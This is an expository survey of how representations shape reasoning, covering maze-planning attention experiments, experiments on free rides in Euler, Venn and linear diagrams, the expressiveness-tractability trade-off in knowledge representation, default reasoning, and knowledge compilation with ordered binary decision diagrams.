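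The experiments used mazes on a screen. Each step subtracted 1 from the value of a mental picture of the maze, and so did each obstacle included in the picture. Suppose the best route takes 12 steps and only two of the seven obstacles affect which way to go. A picture with all seven has a value of −12 − 7 = −19, while a picture with only those two has a value of −12 − 2 = −14. A picture with neither takes even less thought, but the plan may lead straight into an obstacle, and every failed attempt to move counts as another step.

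In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes, with a new start, goal and set of obstacles every time. After each maze, the researchers highlighted each obstacle in turn and asked participants how aware of it they had been. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth considering according to the model. This was still true when the obstacles disappeared before people began to move, which forced them to plan the whole route first.

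To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they pass, Ho and colleagues designed mazes where some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. They then showed people two possible positions for an obstacle and asked which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were, even after the researchers accounted for the memories of two other groups. One group had only looked at the mazes, and the other had followed a trail along someone else's route without planning.

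In another version, people saw an obstacle only when they moved the mouse over it. They tended to look at the obstacles the model selected, and for longer. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other explanations, including common ways of searching for a route and simple distances. On each of nine measures of behaviour, removing their model from the combined prediction worsened the fit by the largest or second-largest amount.

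This is good evidence that people attend mostly to what their plan depends on, but it doesn't explain how they know what that is. To find the best picture, the researchers' program worked out a full plan for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible subsets of the seven obstacles, which takes far more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues say they don't mean this as a description of what people do, and they leave the question of how people do it for later research.

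Later researchers reanalysed their data, ran a new maze experiment, and found that people's awareness of obstacles depends partly on where they look. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of the ones nearest to it, even when it had no effect on the route. Their awareness was closer to the model's predictions when the important obstacles were mostly on one side of the maze, left or right. There was no consistent effect for the top and bottom halves. The model fitted better when the researchers averaged each obstacle's importance with that of its neighbours within three squares. People differed a lot in how strongly neighbouring obstacles affected them.

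So people seem to select areas of the maze as well as individual obstacles, and they don't always leave out exactly what the plan doesn't need. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the model in reverse, to infer from people's actions what they had paid attention to. It notes that earlier experiments used simple settings to keep tight control, so it is less certain how well the model describes everyday planning.

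### Omissions that remove the solution

Waszek cautions that Euler's letters help only because the solution happens not to depend on anything they leave out, and that the theory can't predict which omissions will help. If people in Königsberg had wanted the shortest walk that crosses every bridge at least once, they would have needed the lengths of the streets.

When the rules are complete, we can sometimes prove that an omission is safe. In Amarel's puzzle, swapping two missionaries never makes a safe crossing dangerous, so we can count them instead of naming them. John McCarthy argued that people usually don't have complete rules. In McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 paper, a listener suggests using a bridge upstream, because nobody said there wasn't one, and later objects that the boat might leak. Adding a bridge and a leak doesn't contradict the puzzle, but Amarel's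 three numbers would no longer describe it adequately. Readers of a puzzle can assume that nothing else is relevant, but McCarthy thought that someone beside a real river should treat that assumption as a hypothesis.

McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, lists about twenty changes to the puzzle that people understand easily but that cause trouble for fixed descriptions like Amarel's. For instance, if the biggest missionary can't share the boat, the puzzle has no solution, but the three numbers still give the same eleven crossings.

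In another of McCarthy's variations, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. He notes that the puzzle still has a solution, but the three numbers don't show it. The original plan now fails at the eighth crossing, from 020 to 031, when a cannibal has to row back alone. The only cannibal on the far bank can't row, because the one who can had to bring the boat back at the fourth crossing and has stayed on the starting bank since.

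Two extra crossings after the sixth solve the problem. The missionary who can row takes the cannibal who can row to the far bank and brings back a cannibal who can't. The plan then continues as before, with a cannibal on the far bank who can row back, and takes thirteen crossings in total.

In Amarel's notation, the two extra crossings go from 221 to 110 and back to 221, so they seem to change nothing. His search procedure drops any sequence that returns to an earlier arrangement, so it would never try them. To find this solution, a program needs to record where the two rowers are, which raises the number of arrangements from 32 to 72.

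## The view that the structure of a representation should draw the conclusions

Leaving out details shortens a search but does not eliminate it. Many people who study diagrams look for representations that make some of the searching unnecessary. They think the best representation obeys the same constraints as its subject, so that correctly recording the premises also records their consequences.

Blake, Stapleton, Rodgers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations*, give an example with five statements about a group of travellers:

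- All the travellers who went to Denmark also went to Germany.
- All those who went to Oman also went to Denmark.
- All those who went to Uganda also went to Denmark.
- No one went to both Germany and Mali.
- No one went to both Oman and Uganda.

An Euler diagram can show the visitors to each country as a circle. Denmark's circle goes inside Germany's, and Mali's goes outside Germany's. Oman's and Uganda's both go inside Denmark's, without overlapping.

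Five countries make ten pairs. The statements cover five of these pairs, and the other five can be read from the drawing. It shows that everyone who visited Oman or Uganda also visited Germany, and that no one who visited Mali visited Denmark, Oman or Uganda. Nobody has to draw these facts on purpose. They appear because if one circle is inside a second and the second is inside a third, the first must also be inside the third, and the same is true of groups.

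A written list can contain a contradiction that no arrangement of circles can show. For example, someone could add "One person visited Oman but not Germany" to the list, even though it contradicts the sentences already there.

### Free rides and observational advantages

In his 1996 thesis, Atsushi Shimojima called conclusions that appear in this way "free rides". Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima define the idea exactly in *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information* (2017), in terms of what a reader can observe and what they have to infer.

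They start with arrangements of marks that express something true or false. The formula R ⊆ P, which means that everything in R is also in P, has only one such arrangement, with R on the left of the symbol and P on the right. In an Euler diagram, every pair of circles is such an arrangement. Observing a fact means picking out one of these arrangements and restating only what it expresses. A fact is observable from a list only if it is observable from a single item, so combining two items counts as inference.

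Suppose someone translates a list of statements into a diagram that is true in exactly the same situations. A conclusion is a free ride if

1. every statement on the list is observable from the diagram,
2. the conclusion is observable from the diagram, and
3. the conclusion is not observable from the list.

Stapleton and Shimojima's wider notion, the observational advantage, drops condition 1, so it can compare any two equivalent representations, even when neither is a translation of the other. Sometimes sentences have the advantage over diagrams. Suppose one diagram shows that P and Q are the same set, and a second shows that Q and R have nothing in common. A reader has to combine them to learn that P and R have nothing in common. The sentences "P = Q" and "P and R have nothing in common" are together equivalent to the two diagrams, but the reader can read the conclusion directly from the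 second sentence.

Stapleton and colleagues prove that Euler diagrams do very well by this measure. A suitable diagram lets a reader observe every relation that follows from a list of statements about sets, whereas the list shows only the statements themselves. Observational advantage is more attractive than ease of use as an explanation in one respect, because anyone can work it out from the rules of a notation before testing readers. But the definition doesn't take the reader into account. Shimojima accepted that a free ride saves only the deduction, and someone still has to notice and interpret what has appeared in the diagram.

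### Testing free rides on people

In two online experiments, Blake and colleagues tested whether free rides help. Each question gave five statements about five countries, and people had to choose which of four further statements must be true, or "none of the above". The right answer was a subset statement ("Everyone who visited Uganda visited Germany") in ten of the twenty questions and a disjointness statement ("No one visited both Mali and Uganda") in the other ten. Everyone did four practice questions first.

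In the first experiment, 404 people saw either the text alone or the text with one of three diagrams:

- An Euler diagram, as above.
- A linear diagram, which has a horizontal line for each country. If Oman's line covers only positions that Denmark's also covers, everyone who visited Oman visited Denmark. If two lines share no positions, no one visited both countries.
- A Venn diagram, which always has the same five overlapping ellipses, with a region for each of the 32 possible combinations of countries. Shading marks the combinations that nobody has. For the travellers above, it covers 26 of the 32 regions.

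The three diagrams have the same free rides. In the second experiment, 417 new people saw either the text or one of the diagrams without any text.

The table gives the share of right answers. Its last two columns compare each group with the text-only group in the same experiment. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The time is for questions answered correctly.

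| Group | People | All questions | Subset | Disjointness | Odds against text | Time against text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | | | |
| Text | 99 | 51% | 60% | 42% | 1 | 1 |
| Text and linear | 99 | 88% | 88% | 87% | 6.7 | 0.62 |
| Text and Venn | 103 | 51% | 50% | 52% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Text and Euler | 103 | 91% | 92% | 90% | about 10 | 0.65 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | | | |
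| Text | 103 | 52% | 62% | 41% | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 103 | 89% | 89% | 90% | 7.9 | 0.53 |
| Venn | 112 | 60% | 55% | 65% | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| Euler | 99 | 91% | 89% | 92% | about 9 | 0.57 |

(For the second experiment, the published tables give the text and Venn figures for the two types of question the wrong way round. The order here is the one that fits the overall rates and the odds.)

People answered about nine in ten questions correctly with Euler or linear diagrams and about half correctly from text alone, and they were also much faster with the diagrams. For linear diagrams with text, the 95% confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from 4.5 to 10, so even the lower end is a large effect. There was no reliable difference between Euler and linear diagrams in either experiment.

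Adding a Venn diagram to the text gave no overall gain, because it raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of 1.49 on disjointness questions but lowered them by a factor of 1.51 on subset questions.

Most of this difference came from the text. People with Venn diagrams did about equally badly on subset and disjointness questions, but people with only the text found subset questions easier. To see that everyone who visited Uganda visited Germany, they had to link two statements of the same kind. To see that no one visited both Mali and Uganda, they had to link the same two statements and then combine the result with a "no one" statement. Blake and colleagues suspect that mixing the two kinds of statement makes disjointness questions hard.

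To answer a subset question with a Venn diagram, a reader has to find the unshaded part of Uganda's ellipse and check that it lies inside Germany's. The other four ellipses cut Uganda's into 16 pieces. To answer a disjointness question, the reader has to find where two ellipses overlap and check that the whole overlap is shaded. People see complete ellipses easily, but they have to assemble these regions from pieces. With an Euler diagram, the reader only has to compare two complete circles to answer either question.

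It's still odd that a diagram could make people do worse when they were free to ignore it. People with the diagram took about as long as people with only the text, so they probably weren't checking the diagram against the text. Presumably many of them trusted the diagram and misread it.

When Venn diagrams were shown without the text, people did better overall than with sentences, but all of the gain in accuracy came from disjointness questions. On subset questions they got 55% right with the diagrams and 62% with the text, a difference small enough to be chance. Blake and colleagues treat Venn diagrams as better for subset questions too, but their own test doesn't support that. They also suggest that text and Venn diagrams together confuse people. That may be right, but it relies on comparing two experiments run at different times.

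Many participants also left before finishing. In the first experiment, at least 54 left the Venn group, compared with 11 in the Euler group. In the second, 47 left the text group, 36 the Venn group and 8 the Euler group. If those who left were the ones struggling, the results understate the advantage of Euler and linear diagrams over text and Venn diagrams.

These results are a problem for the view that free rides explain why diagrams help. Euler and Venn diagrams offered the same free rides, yet in the first experiment the odds of a right answer were about ten times higher with Euler diagrams. Blake and colleagues think the reason may be that separate circles resemble separate groups, while shading doesn't resemble emptiness. This is plausible, but the experiments can't isolate that effect, because the Venn diagrams also had many more regions and used ellipses instead of circles. Participants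 might also have read the shading better after more than four practice questions. The experiments also don't measure the effort of drawing, since the researchers supplied every diagram.

### What a drawing has to settle

One question from the experiments shows the main drawback of these forms. Its premises are that no one who visited Albania also visited Croatia, Denmark or Oman, that everyone who visited Croatia visited Denmark, and that everyone who visited Mali visited Albania. The correct conclusion is that no one visited both Mali and Oman.

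Nothing follows from the premises about Oman and Denmark, but anyone who draws Oman's circle has to put it somewhere. Putting it apart from Denmark's suggests that no one visited both countries, and putting it inside suggests that everyone who visited Oman also visited Denmark. This is the problem of over-specificity, where a drawing has to settle details that the premises leave open.

Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander argued in the 1990s that the same limit makes diagrams easy to reason with. A form that can leave little open is less expressive, but it is easier to process because its reader has few possibilities to consider. This is close to Waszek's idea that a notation can help by restricting what people can write. However, a solver who draws Oman's circle apart from Denmark's adds a claim that may be false, whereas one who picks a notation that can't express the street names leaves information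 out.

The usual reply is to add a convention. Stapleton and colleagues allow any region of an Euler diagram to be empty, so the solver can draw Oman's circle overlapping both Denmark's and Croatia's without implying that anyone visited both. But then showing that somebody did visit both requires another mark, such as the crosses that the logician Charles Peirce put in regions that contain something.

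The convention also makes drawings more complicated when we know less. The travellers' diagram at the start of this section has only six regions, counting the one outside every circle. If we knew only that everyone who visited Denmark visited Germany, a diagram for the same five countries would need 24 regions, while a written list would be four lines shorter.

Venn diagrams avoid the problem by drawing every region in advance and shading those that the premises rule out. All five ellipses always stay in the same place, so nobody has to decide where Oman's circle goes. But the reader has to do more work, and the poor results of the Venn groups suggest how much more it can be.

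"Either, or" statements are harder to draw. Suppose we learn that either everyone who visited Oman visited Denmark, or no one visited both. Overlapping circles are too weak, because they allow some of Oman's visitors to have been to Denmark and others not. Shading doesn't help, because we don't know which region to shade. We could make two drawings, one for each possibility, but three independent statements of this kind could require eight.

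Logicians have extended diagrams to handle this. Peirce joined crosses with a line to show that something is in one region or another, and later systems join whole diagrams in the same way. Stapleton and colleagues point out that these extensions lose an advantage of ordinary Euler diagrams, where a reader can look at two circles, ignore the rest, and still learn something true. Once a diagram can be negated or be one half of an "either, or", seeing P's circle inside Q's no longer tells the reader how P and Q are related. The reader has to take in the whole construction first, as with a sentence.

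Whether a notation has this advantage depends more on its design than on whether it uses pictures or words. Sentences can gain it by giving up some expressiveness, as in a list of statements joined only by "and", where a reader can take any item on its own. Some diagrams lack it. In Peirce's existential graphs, each separate component expresses only one fact, so Stapleton and colleagues find no free ride where an Euler diagram of the same information has one.

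### Maps and structural representation

Maps give free rides with distances. Suppose towns A and B are 8 km apart, and towns C, to the north, and D, to the south, are each 5 km from both A and B. Anyone who marks the four towns on a map to scale can find by measuring that C and D are 6 km apart. From the distances alone, they would have to use Pythagoras' theorem to find that C and D are each 3 km from the line between A and B, then add the two.

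A map's advantage over a table of distances grows with the number of towns. Fifty towns have 1,225 pairs, so the table needs 1,225 entries. A fifty-first town adds fifty entries to the table but only one dot to the map. The dot gives all fifty distances because distances on paper follow the same geometry as distances on reasonably flat ground.

If the geometries differ, a reader can draw false conclusions from the map. Travel times don't behave like distances on paper, since a mountain road may be slow and a one-way street may make the trip back longer. On many metro maps, the gaps between stations aren't to scale, and someone who uses them to estimate a walk may be badly wrong. The lines between stations are still reliable, so a user has to know which of a map's features carry meaning. Stapleton and colleagues use a metro map to show how a reader can look at two stations and the line joining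 them without studying the rest.

Philosophers call maps and similar forms structural representations because relations among their parts correspond to relations among the things represented. Many believe the brain uses such maps to navigate. In *Quantifying information in structural representations* (2025), Mann asks how much of the information in such a representation comes from its structure.

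In Mann's simplest example, eight people are labeled A to H, and the sign AB means that A is taller than B. There are 8 × 7 = 56 possible signs. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so each sign carries log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits. Knowing which two letters are in the sign, but not their order, narrows the 56 possibilities to two, which takes about 4.8 bits. The order supplies the remaining bit, so a relation between letters carries one bit of information about a relation between people.

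The amount of information a relation adds can depend on what it connects. In another of Mann's examples, a map has a north, south, east and west quarter, and each is red or blue. If a reader knows that two quarters are red and two are blue, six maps are possible. Learning that one red quarter is to the upper left of the other leaves two maps, a gain of about 1.6 bits. Learning instead that a red quarter is to the upper left of a blue one leaves three, a gain of one bit.

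But this doesn't explain why structure is useful. Mann points out that we could replace the 56 ordered pairs with 56 unrelated symbols, each carrying the same 5.8 bits about the same people. The same is true of maps. The two codes are informationally equivalent, so any benefit must come from how people or programs use them.

Mann therefore looks to computational complexity theory, which studies how the steps and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. So far the theory hasn't shown the benefit either. Theorists generally expect that changing the format won't make an intractable problem tractable, and saving one resource tends to require more of another. For example, a machine could save time by comparing two whole numbers as weights of particles, but the machine would have to be enormous for large numbers that are close together.

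That classification is probably too coarse for maps. Both fifty dots and 1,225 table entries count as manageable, although the difference matters a great deal to whoever maintains the table. Mann recommends comparing particular procedures instead, and including the energy a brain uses, since two steps that count equally in theory may use very different amounts. Maps may also tolerate errors better. A dot slightly out of place makes every distance from it slightly wrong, but Mann notes that the theory usually treats an answer as simply right or wrong. In the *Editors' introduction* to the journal issue containing Mann's paper, Artiga and Martínez (2025) say that the value of the notion of structural representation is still undecided.

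## The view that knowledge should be stated explicitly in a general language

A sentence can record partial knowledge with a single "or", which is awkward to do in a drawing. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) proposes a program that reasons about the world mainly with sentences. The program can store pictures and sounds in other forms, but it holds general laws, goals and descriptions of its own data as sentences in a formal logical language. People add the facts they know without deciding how the facts will be used, and the program looks for a plan that it can prove will work.

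The declarative approach states knowledge explicitly in a general language. *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) illustrates it with two small programs that print the colours of things. One consists of instructions, such as "if the question is about snow, print 'It's white'". The other stores a list of facts, such as "the colour of snow is white", with a general instruction to look up a colour and print it. Both programs print the same answers, including the false one that the sky is yellow, so stating knowledge as facts doesn't guarantee that it's correct. But the list of facts can also help answer questions nobody planned for, such as which things are green.

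*Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) adds that people can correct or extend a list of facts without changing the procedures that reason with it. Such a system can also justify its conclusions. If it advises against a drug, it can show the patient's recorded allergy and the steps from there to the advice. The main drawback is speed. Someone who only needs to find shortest routes is better off with an algorithm designed for that than with general reasoning from a definition of "shortest".

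Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, argue for knowledge that is explicit in a stricter sense, meaning that it is stored outside the system that produced it, where others can read, cite and revise it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are often replaced within months. Much of what an agent learns stays in the weights of its neural network, where nobody can read it or move it to a different network. But an agent could write down, for example, that when an online shop's checkout times out after payment, one should check the order history before trying again. A person or another agent could then test this advice, correct it or combine it with other advice. Gao and colleagues want each entry to include its source, how well supported it is and the conditions under which it holds, since the advice may be right for one shop and wrong for another.

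They accept that implicit knowledge remains indispensable for perception, fluent writing and quickly recognising patterns, and that explicit knowledge has been expensive to collect. Cyc, a hand-built collection of everyday facts, took large investments and remained incomplete. They think machines can now do most of the collecting, and that the harder problem is keeping the collection useful as it grows. Their paper is a proposal, and one of the tests they call for is a comparison with agents that work directly from their raw records. Unlike McCarthy and Hayes, they keep tables, programs, equations and text in their own forms. Tables, for instance, are much better than text for counting things.

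### Expressing facts and finding solutions

McCarthy and Hayes divide intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world in a form from which solutions to problems follow, and the heuristic part finds those solutions. A representation is epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have, and heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning they use to solve a problem.

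A description of a room as a collection of particles may be correct, and McCarthy and Hayes call it metaphysically adequate because the world could have that form. But nobody could use it to record that John is at home, since nobody knows where all of John's particles are. Ordinary language records this easily, but it can't express what people know about recognising a particular face, and opponents of stating knowledge explicitly think that much of our knowledge is like that.

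McCarthy and Hayes deal almost entirely with expressing facts. To separate this from the search for solutions, they imagine a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". A person supplies the steps of a proof, and the program only checks them and acts on the conclusion.

This separation explains part of the disagreement with Simon. He measured how much work it takes to reach a solution, while McCarthy and Hayes first wanted to know whether the solution followed from the recorded facts.

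### Explicit and implicit belief

To discuss how much work it takes to reason from stored sentences, we need to distinguish what a reasoner accepts from what merely follows from it. The usual logic of belief, which goes back to Hintikka, doesn't make this distinction. It counts people as believing whatever is true in every possible world their beliefs leave open, so by this logic they believe every consequence of their beliefs, however hard it is to find.

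Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, treats the logical consequences of a person's beliefs as implicit beliefs, and the beliefs the person readily accepts as explicit. Levesque defines explicit belief using "situations", which resemble possible worlds except that a sentence can also be both true and false, or neither. A person explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation that their beliefs allow.

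The two earlier premises were that the lamp is broken or the fuse has blown, and that the lamp is broken or the fuse has not blown. A situation that makes "the fuse has blown" both true and false makes both premises true, even if it doesn't make "the lamp is broken" true. So someone can explicitly believe both premises without explicitly believing that the lamp is broken. They still believe it implicitly, because no possible world contains such a contradiction.

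Explicit belief is also much easier to compute. If the stored sentences and the question are both lists of "or" statements, the program only has to check that each statement in the question includes all the alternatives of some stored statement. For example, "the fuse has blown or the lamp is broken" implies "the fuse has blown, the lamp is broken or the switch is off".

This account of explicit belief describes people inaccurately in two ways. It allows someone to explicitly believe that the fuse has blown, and that either the fuse has not blown or the lamp is broken, without explicitly believing that the lamp is broken. Most people would draw that conclusion at once. It also implies that anyone who explicitly believes that the lamp is broken explicitly believes that the lamp is broken or quarks have spin, even if they have never heard of quarks. One of the logics in *Belief, Awareness,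 and Limited Reasoning* avoids the second problem by requiring, roughly, that people be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it.

### The trade-off between expressiveness and tractability

Levesque and Brachman want a system to work out what its stored sentences imply, correctly and in a reasonable time. As in the scandal of deduction, some questions may take far too long to answer, and others may never be answered. This matters a great deal to a robot that has to find out whether it is raining before it can act, though it may not matter to a mathematician, who can stop a program after a few months if it seems to be getting nowhere.

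Sentences can record partial knowledge, but this also makes reasoning with them difficult. "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" leaves open which one is, and "Bill has a male cousin" doesn't identify the cousin. Levesque and Brachman think the expressive power of logic lies mostly in what it lets people leave unsaid. The reasoner has to cover every possibility that remains open.

Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability*, show the effect with equations. Suppose that x − y = 1, and that either x + 2y = 4 or 3x − y = 7. Is y greater than 0? The usual method for linear equations can't handle "or", so we have to solve the problem twice:

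- If x + 2y = 4, then x = 2 and y = 1.
- If 3x − y = 7, then x = 3 and y = 2.

Either way, y is greater than 0. With two such choices there are four systems to solve, and with n choices there are 2ⁿ. Thirty choices give 1,073,741,824 systems, although each one is easy.

A solver can often skip many of these combinations. If one choice includes the option x + y = 1 and another includes x + y = 2, no solution can use both, which rules out a quarter of the billion at once. But nobody knows a method that finds enough shortcuts in every case.

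A small addition to a language can cause this trouble. Levesque and Brachman study a language for describing types of people and things, such as "a person whose friends are all doctors". A program has to decide whether everyone who fits one description must also fit another. In the basic language, it can compare the descriptions part by part, which takes at most about four times as long when their length doubles.

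Levesque and Brachman then add a way to narrow a relation, for example from friends to male friends. Suppose that all of Ann's male friends are tall, and all her friends who are doctors are rich. Then her male friends who are doctors are all tall and rich. Neither part of Ann's description implies this alone, so the program has to combine them. They prove that combinations like this can encode any problem in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so no efficient method is likely to exist.

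### Whether to restrict the language

One response is to leave out any construct that could make reasoning slow. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, argue that a general-purpose system restricted in this way stops being general-purpose. They draw on experience with NIKL, a restricted language for defining concepts. Systems like NIKL automatically place each new concept in a hierarchy, so that a request for the area of a three-sided polygon leads to the formula for triangles. If users can't define a concept in the language, they have to either enter it as a bare name, which the system can't place in the hierarchy, or build their own extension outside the system. These extensions bring back the slow reasoning, in a different form for each application.

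Doyle and Patil also think that worst-case speed is the wrong thing to measure. A construct that could make reasoning slow may do no harm if people use it sparingly. No guaranteed speed is fast enough for every task, because there can always be a more urgent one. The value of an answer also matters, not just the computation needed to reach it. They would judge a system by its expected usefulness, and would let it accept definitions whose consequences it can't fully work out.

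Their complaint about restricted languages is convincing, because moving the difficult reasoning into users' own programs doesn't make it easier. Their alternative is hard to apply, because to estimate usefulness a designer has to know which questions people will ask and how much each answer is worth. Levesque and Brachman had rejected average speed as a standard because nobody seemed able to say what an average question looks like.

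The two sides are closer than this suggests. Levesque and Brachman don't think any one language is best, and they describe a system, KRYPTON, that combines full logic with a specialised language for definitions. A theorem prover handles the general reasoning, and a faster procedure handles the definitions. Delgrande and colleagues treat a limited language and an incomplete reasoning procedure as alternative ways to keep inference tractable.

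### Leaving things unsaid by convention

A system can also avoid case-by-case reasoning by adopting a convention about what to conclude when something isn't stated. Levesque and Brachman imagine a small university database that lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373, and a mathematics course, mat100. Read as logical sentences, these entries don't determine how many courses the computer science department offers, because there might be others, and csc248 and csc373 might be two names for the same course.

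Anyone who uses the database will still answer two, because they assume that different names stand for different courses and that the database lists every course. Under the second assumption, called the closed-world assumption, a fact counts as false if it isn't listed and doesn't follow from the listed facts. Given both assumptions, the program only has to count the listed courses.

The convention works only where it is true of the subject. It suits a university's own list of courses, but a hospital that applied it to allergies would treat patients who had never been asked about them as having none. It also rules out some useful partial knowledge. Suppose the university knows that csc148 or csc149 or both are computer science courses, and that csc373 is the department's only course with an odd number. There must then be three courses, including csc148, but counting entries would not give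 that answer.

Complete knowledge isn't always easy to use, either. If we add a third premise about the lamp, that the fuse hasn't blown if the lamp is broken, the only possibility left is that the lamp is broken and the fuse is fine. But a program still has to reason by cases to discover this. Brachman and Levesque call a set of sentences vivid when it lists directly which basic facts are true and which are false. They also describe making sentences more vivid by giving up detail, such as by replacing "the picnic is on 2, 3 or 4 June" with a single interval.

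Representing change over time requires another convention. McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that one person could talk to another by looking up a number in the phone book and dialling it. The proof failed at first because nothing guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. This is the frame problem: with n actions and m properties that can change, one might need up to m × n statements about what stays the same, or a thousand for twenty actions and fifty properties.

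They suggest writing down only what each action changes and assuming that the rest stays the same. Programming languages already work like this, since giving one variable a new value normally leaves the others unchanged. Later languages for describing actions generally build this convention in.

The action itself can also fail. Someone might have torn the page out of the phone book or inked out the number, or the telephone system might be out of order. No list of exceptions could be complete. McCarthy and Hayes therefore propose writing that dialling normally leads to a conversation, which allows that conclusion unless there is evidence against it. They warn that the idea is tentative and might prove useless.

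Reasoning with defaults differs from ordinary logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If we conclude that a phone call will succeed and then learn that the telephones are out of order, we have to withdraw the conclusion. Researchers have developed many logics that allow this, but Delgrande and colleagues say that we arguably still don't know how to reason fully with statements as simple as "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly". Defaults reduce the number of sentences people have to write, but they don't always reduce the work of reasoning. Levesque and Brachman observe that, in the best formal accounts available to them, reasoning with defaults was even harder than reasoning without them.

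### Working out the consequences in advance

If many questions will draw on the same facts, it can help to do much of the reasoning once and store the result, as Napier did with his tables of logarithms. Logicians call this knowledge compilation. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) describes it as translating a set of sentences in advance into a form that makes questions quick to answer.

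Suppose we have four switches, A, B, C and D, and know that an odd number of them are on. We could count the ways this can happen by checking all sixteen settings. Or we could rewrite the statement to say that either an odd number of A and B are on and an even number of C and D are, or the reverse. There are two ways for exactly one of A and B to be on, and two ways for both or neither of C and D to be on, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. The reverse also gives 4, so the total is 8.

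The arithmetic works because the rewritten statement has two properties. The parts joined by "and" never mention the same switch, so we can multiply. Darwiche and Marquis call this property decomposability. The alternatives joined by "or" can never both be true, so we can add. This property is called determinism. The statement "A is on or B is on" isn't deterministic. Two settings of A and B have A on and two have B on, but adding them gives 4 instead of 3 because the setting where both are on gets counted twice.

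Each further condition on the form can make more questions easy to answer, but it can make the compiled version larger. At one extreme, a program can list every setting of the switches that makes the sentences true. It can then answer many kinds of question quickly, but each extra switch can double the length of the list. Darwiche and Marquis recommend choosing the most compact form that efficiently handles the questions and changes a system has to support. They add that no method is likely to compile every set of sentences into a form that is both small and quick to question.

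Knowledge compilation is a compromise between this view and that of Simon and Marr, who wanted forms that suit the task. People can write sentences in a readable general language, and a program can turn them into a form that is faster to reason with. Darwiche and Marquis say that the most powerful compiled forms are unsuitable for humans to write or interpret directly. A compiled form makes some questions easier to answer than others, but people who keep the original sentences can compile them again for different questions. Most of this work concerns the logic of "and", "or" and "not". *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) extends it to sentences with "all" and "some", again focusing on decomposable and deterministic forms.

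### How the order of questions changes the size

One widely used compiled form is the ordered binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that always come in the same order, with identical parts merged and unnecessary questions removed. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) explains that once we fix the order, two formulas with the same meaning always have the same diagram, so engineers can check whether a redesigned circuit still does the same job by comparing diagrams.

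The order of the questions can make an enormous difference to the size. Bryant's example is the formula

(x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or … or (xₙ and yₙ).

Suppose a building has n doors, xᵢ means door i is unlocked, and yᵢ means its alarm is off. The formula is true if a thief can enter unnoticed through at least one door.

If the questions go door by door, in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, we never have much to remember. If a door is unlocked and its alarm is off, the answer is yes. Otherwise, we move on to the next door. The diagram needs one question for each variable, or 2n in total.

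Now suppose we ask about all the locks first and then all the alarms. After the locks, we have to remember exactly which doors are unlocked, because each set of unlocked doors makes a different set of alarms matter. The locks therefore need a complete tree of 2ⁿ − 1 questions, and the alarms need another 2ⁿ − 1. With three doors, for example, four of the eight possible sets include door 1, so the diagram needs four separate questions about door 1's alarm, then two about door 2's and one about door 3's, for a total of seven.

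| Doors | Questions, door by door | Questions, all locks first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 40 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 | 60 | 2,147,483,646 |

Both diagrams give the same answer for every building, so they are informationally equivalent, but only the door-by-door diagram is practical for thirty doors. It is practical because it keeps together the facts that a reader uses together, much like the sketch of the pulleys.

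Someone who knows what the formula is about can see the good order immediately, but a program may not find it. Bollig's *On the Minimization of (Complete) Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* notes that finding the best order is NP-hard, which means that probably no method is fast in every case. Bryant points out that engineers only need an order that avoids exponential growth, and that rules of thumb generally find one for circuits. Some formulas, such as those for the middle digits of a product of two binary numbers, have diagrams that grow exponentially whatever the order.

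### Clutter and useful redundancy

A person can't store everything that follows from their beliefs. The belief that a lamp is broken implies that the lamp is broken or the moon is made of cheese, and it implies endless other conclusions of this kind. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people shouldn't clutter their minds with trivial consequences of what they believe. He also distinguished implication, a relation between sentences, from inference, something people do. If our beliefs imply something absurd, we may do better to give one of them up than to accept the absurd conclusion.

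Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, uses Harman's distinction between manifest beliefs, which are entries in memory, and constructive beliefs, which a system works out again whenever it needs them. In Doyle's account, the system should construct the beliefs it expects to be most useful, which may be more or fewer than those that logically follow from its entries. This handles contradictory entries better than ordinary logic, in which everything follows from a contradiction. Working out which beliefs would be most useful can itself take a lot of reasoning, but Doyle requires only that the system behave as if it had done so.

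Stating more facts explicitly can speed up reasoning. In *Modeling Complex Domains of Actions and Change*, Kakas and Michael wrote descriptions of a zoo's cages, animals and riders, and timed a reasoning program on questions about what must or could be true at a given moment. In one comparison, they asked ten questions with a fuller and a sparser account of the same events. The program answered all ten faster with the fuller account, taking 79 seconds in total instead of 171.

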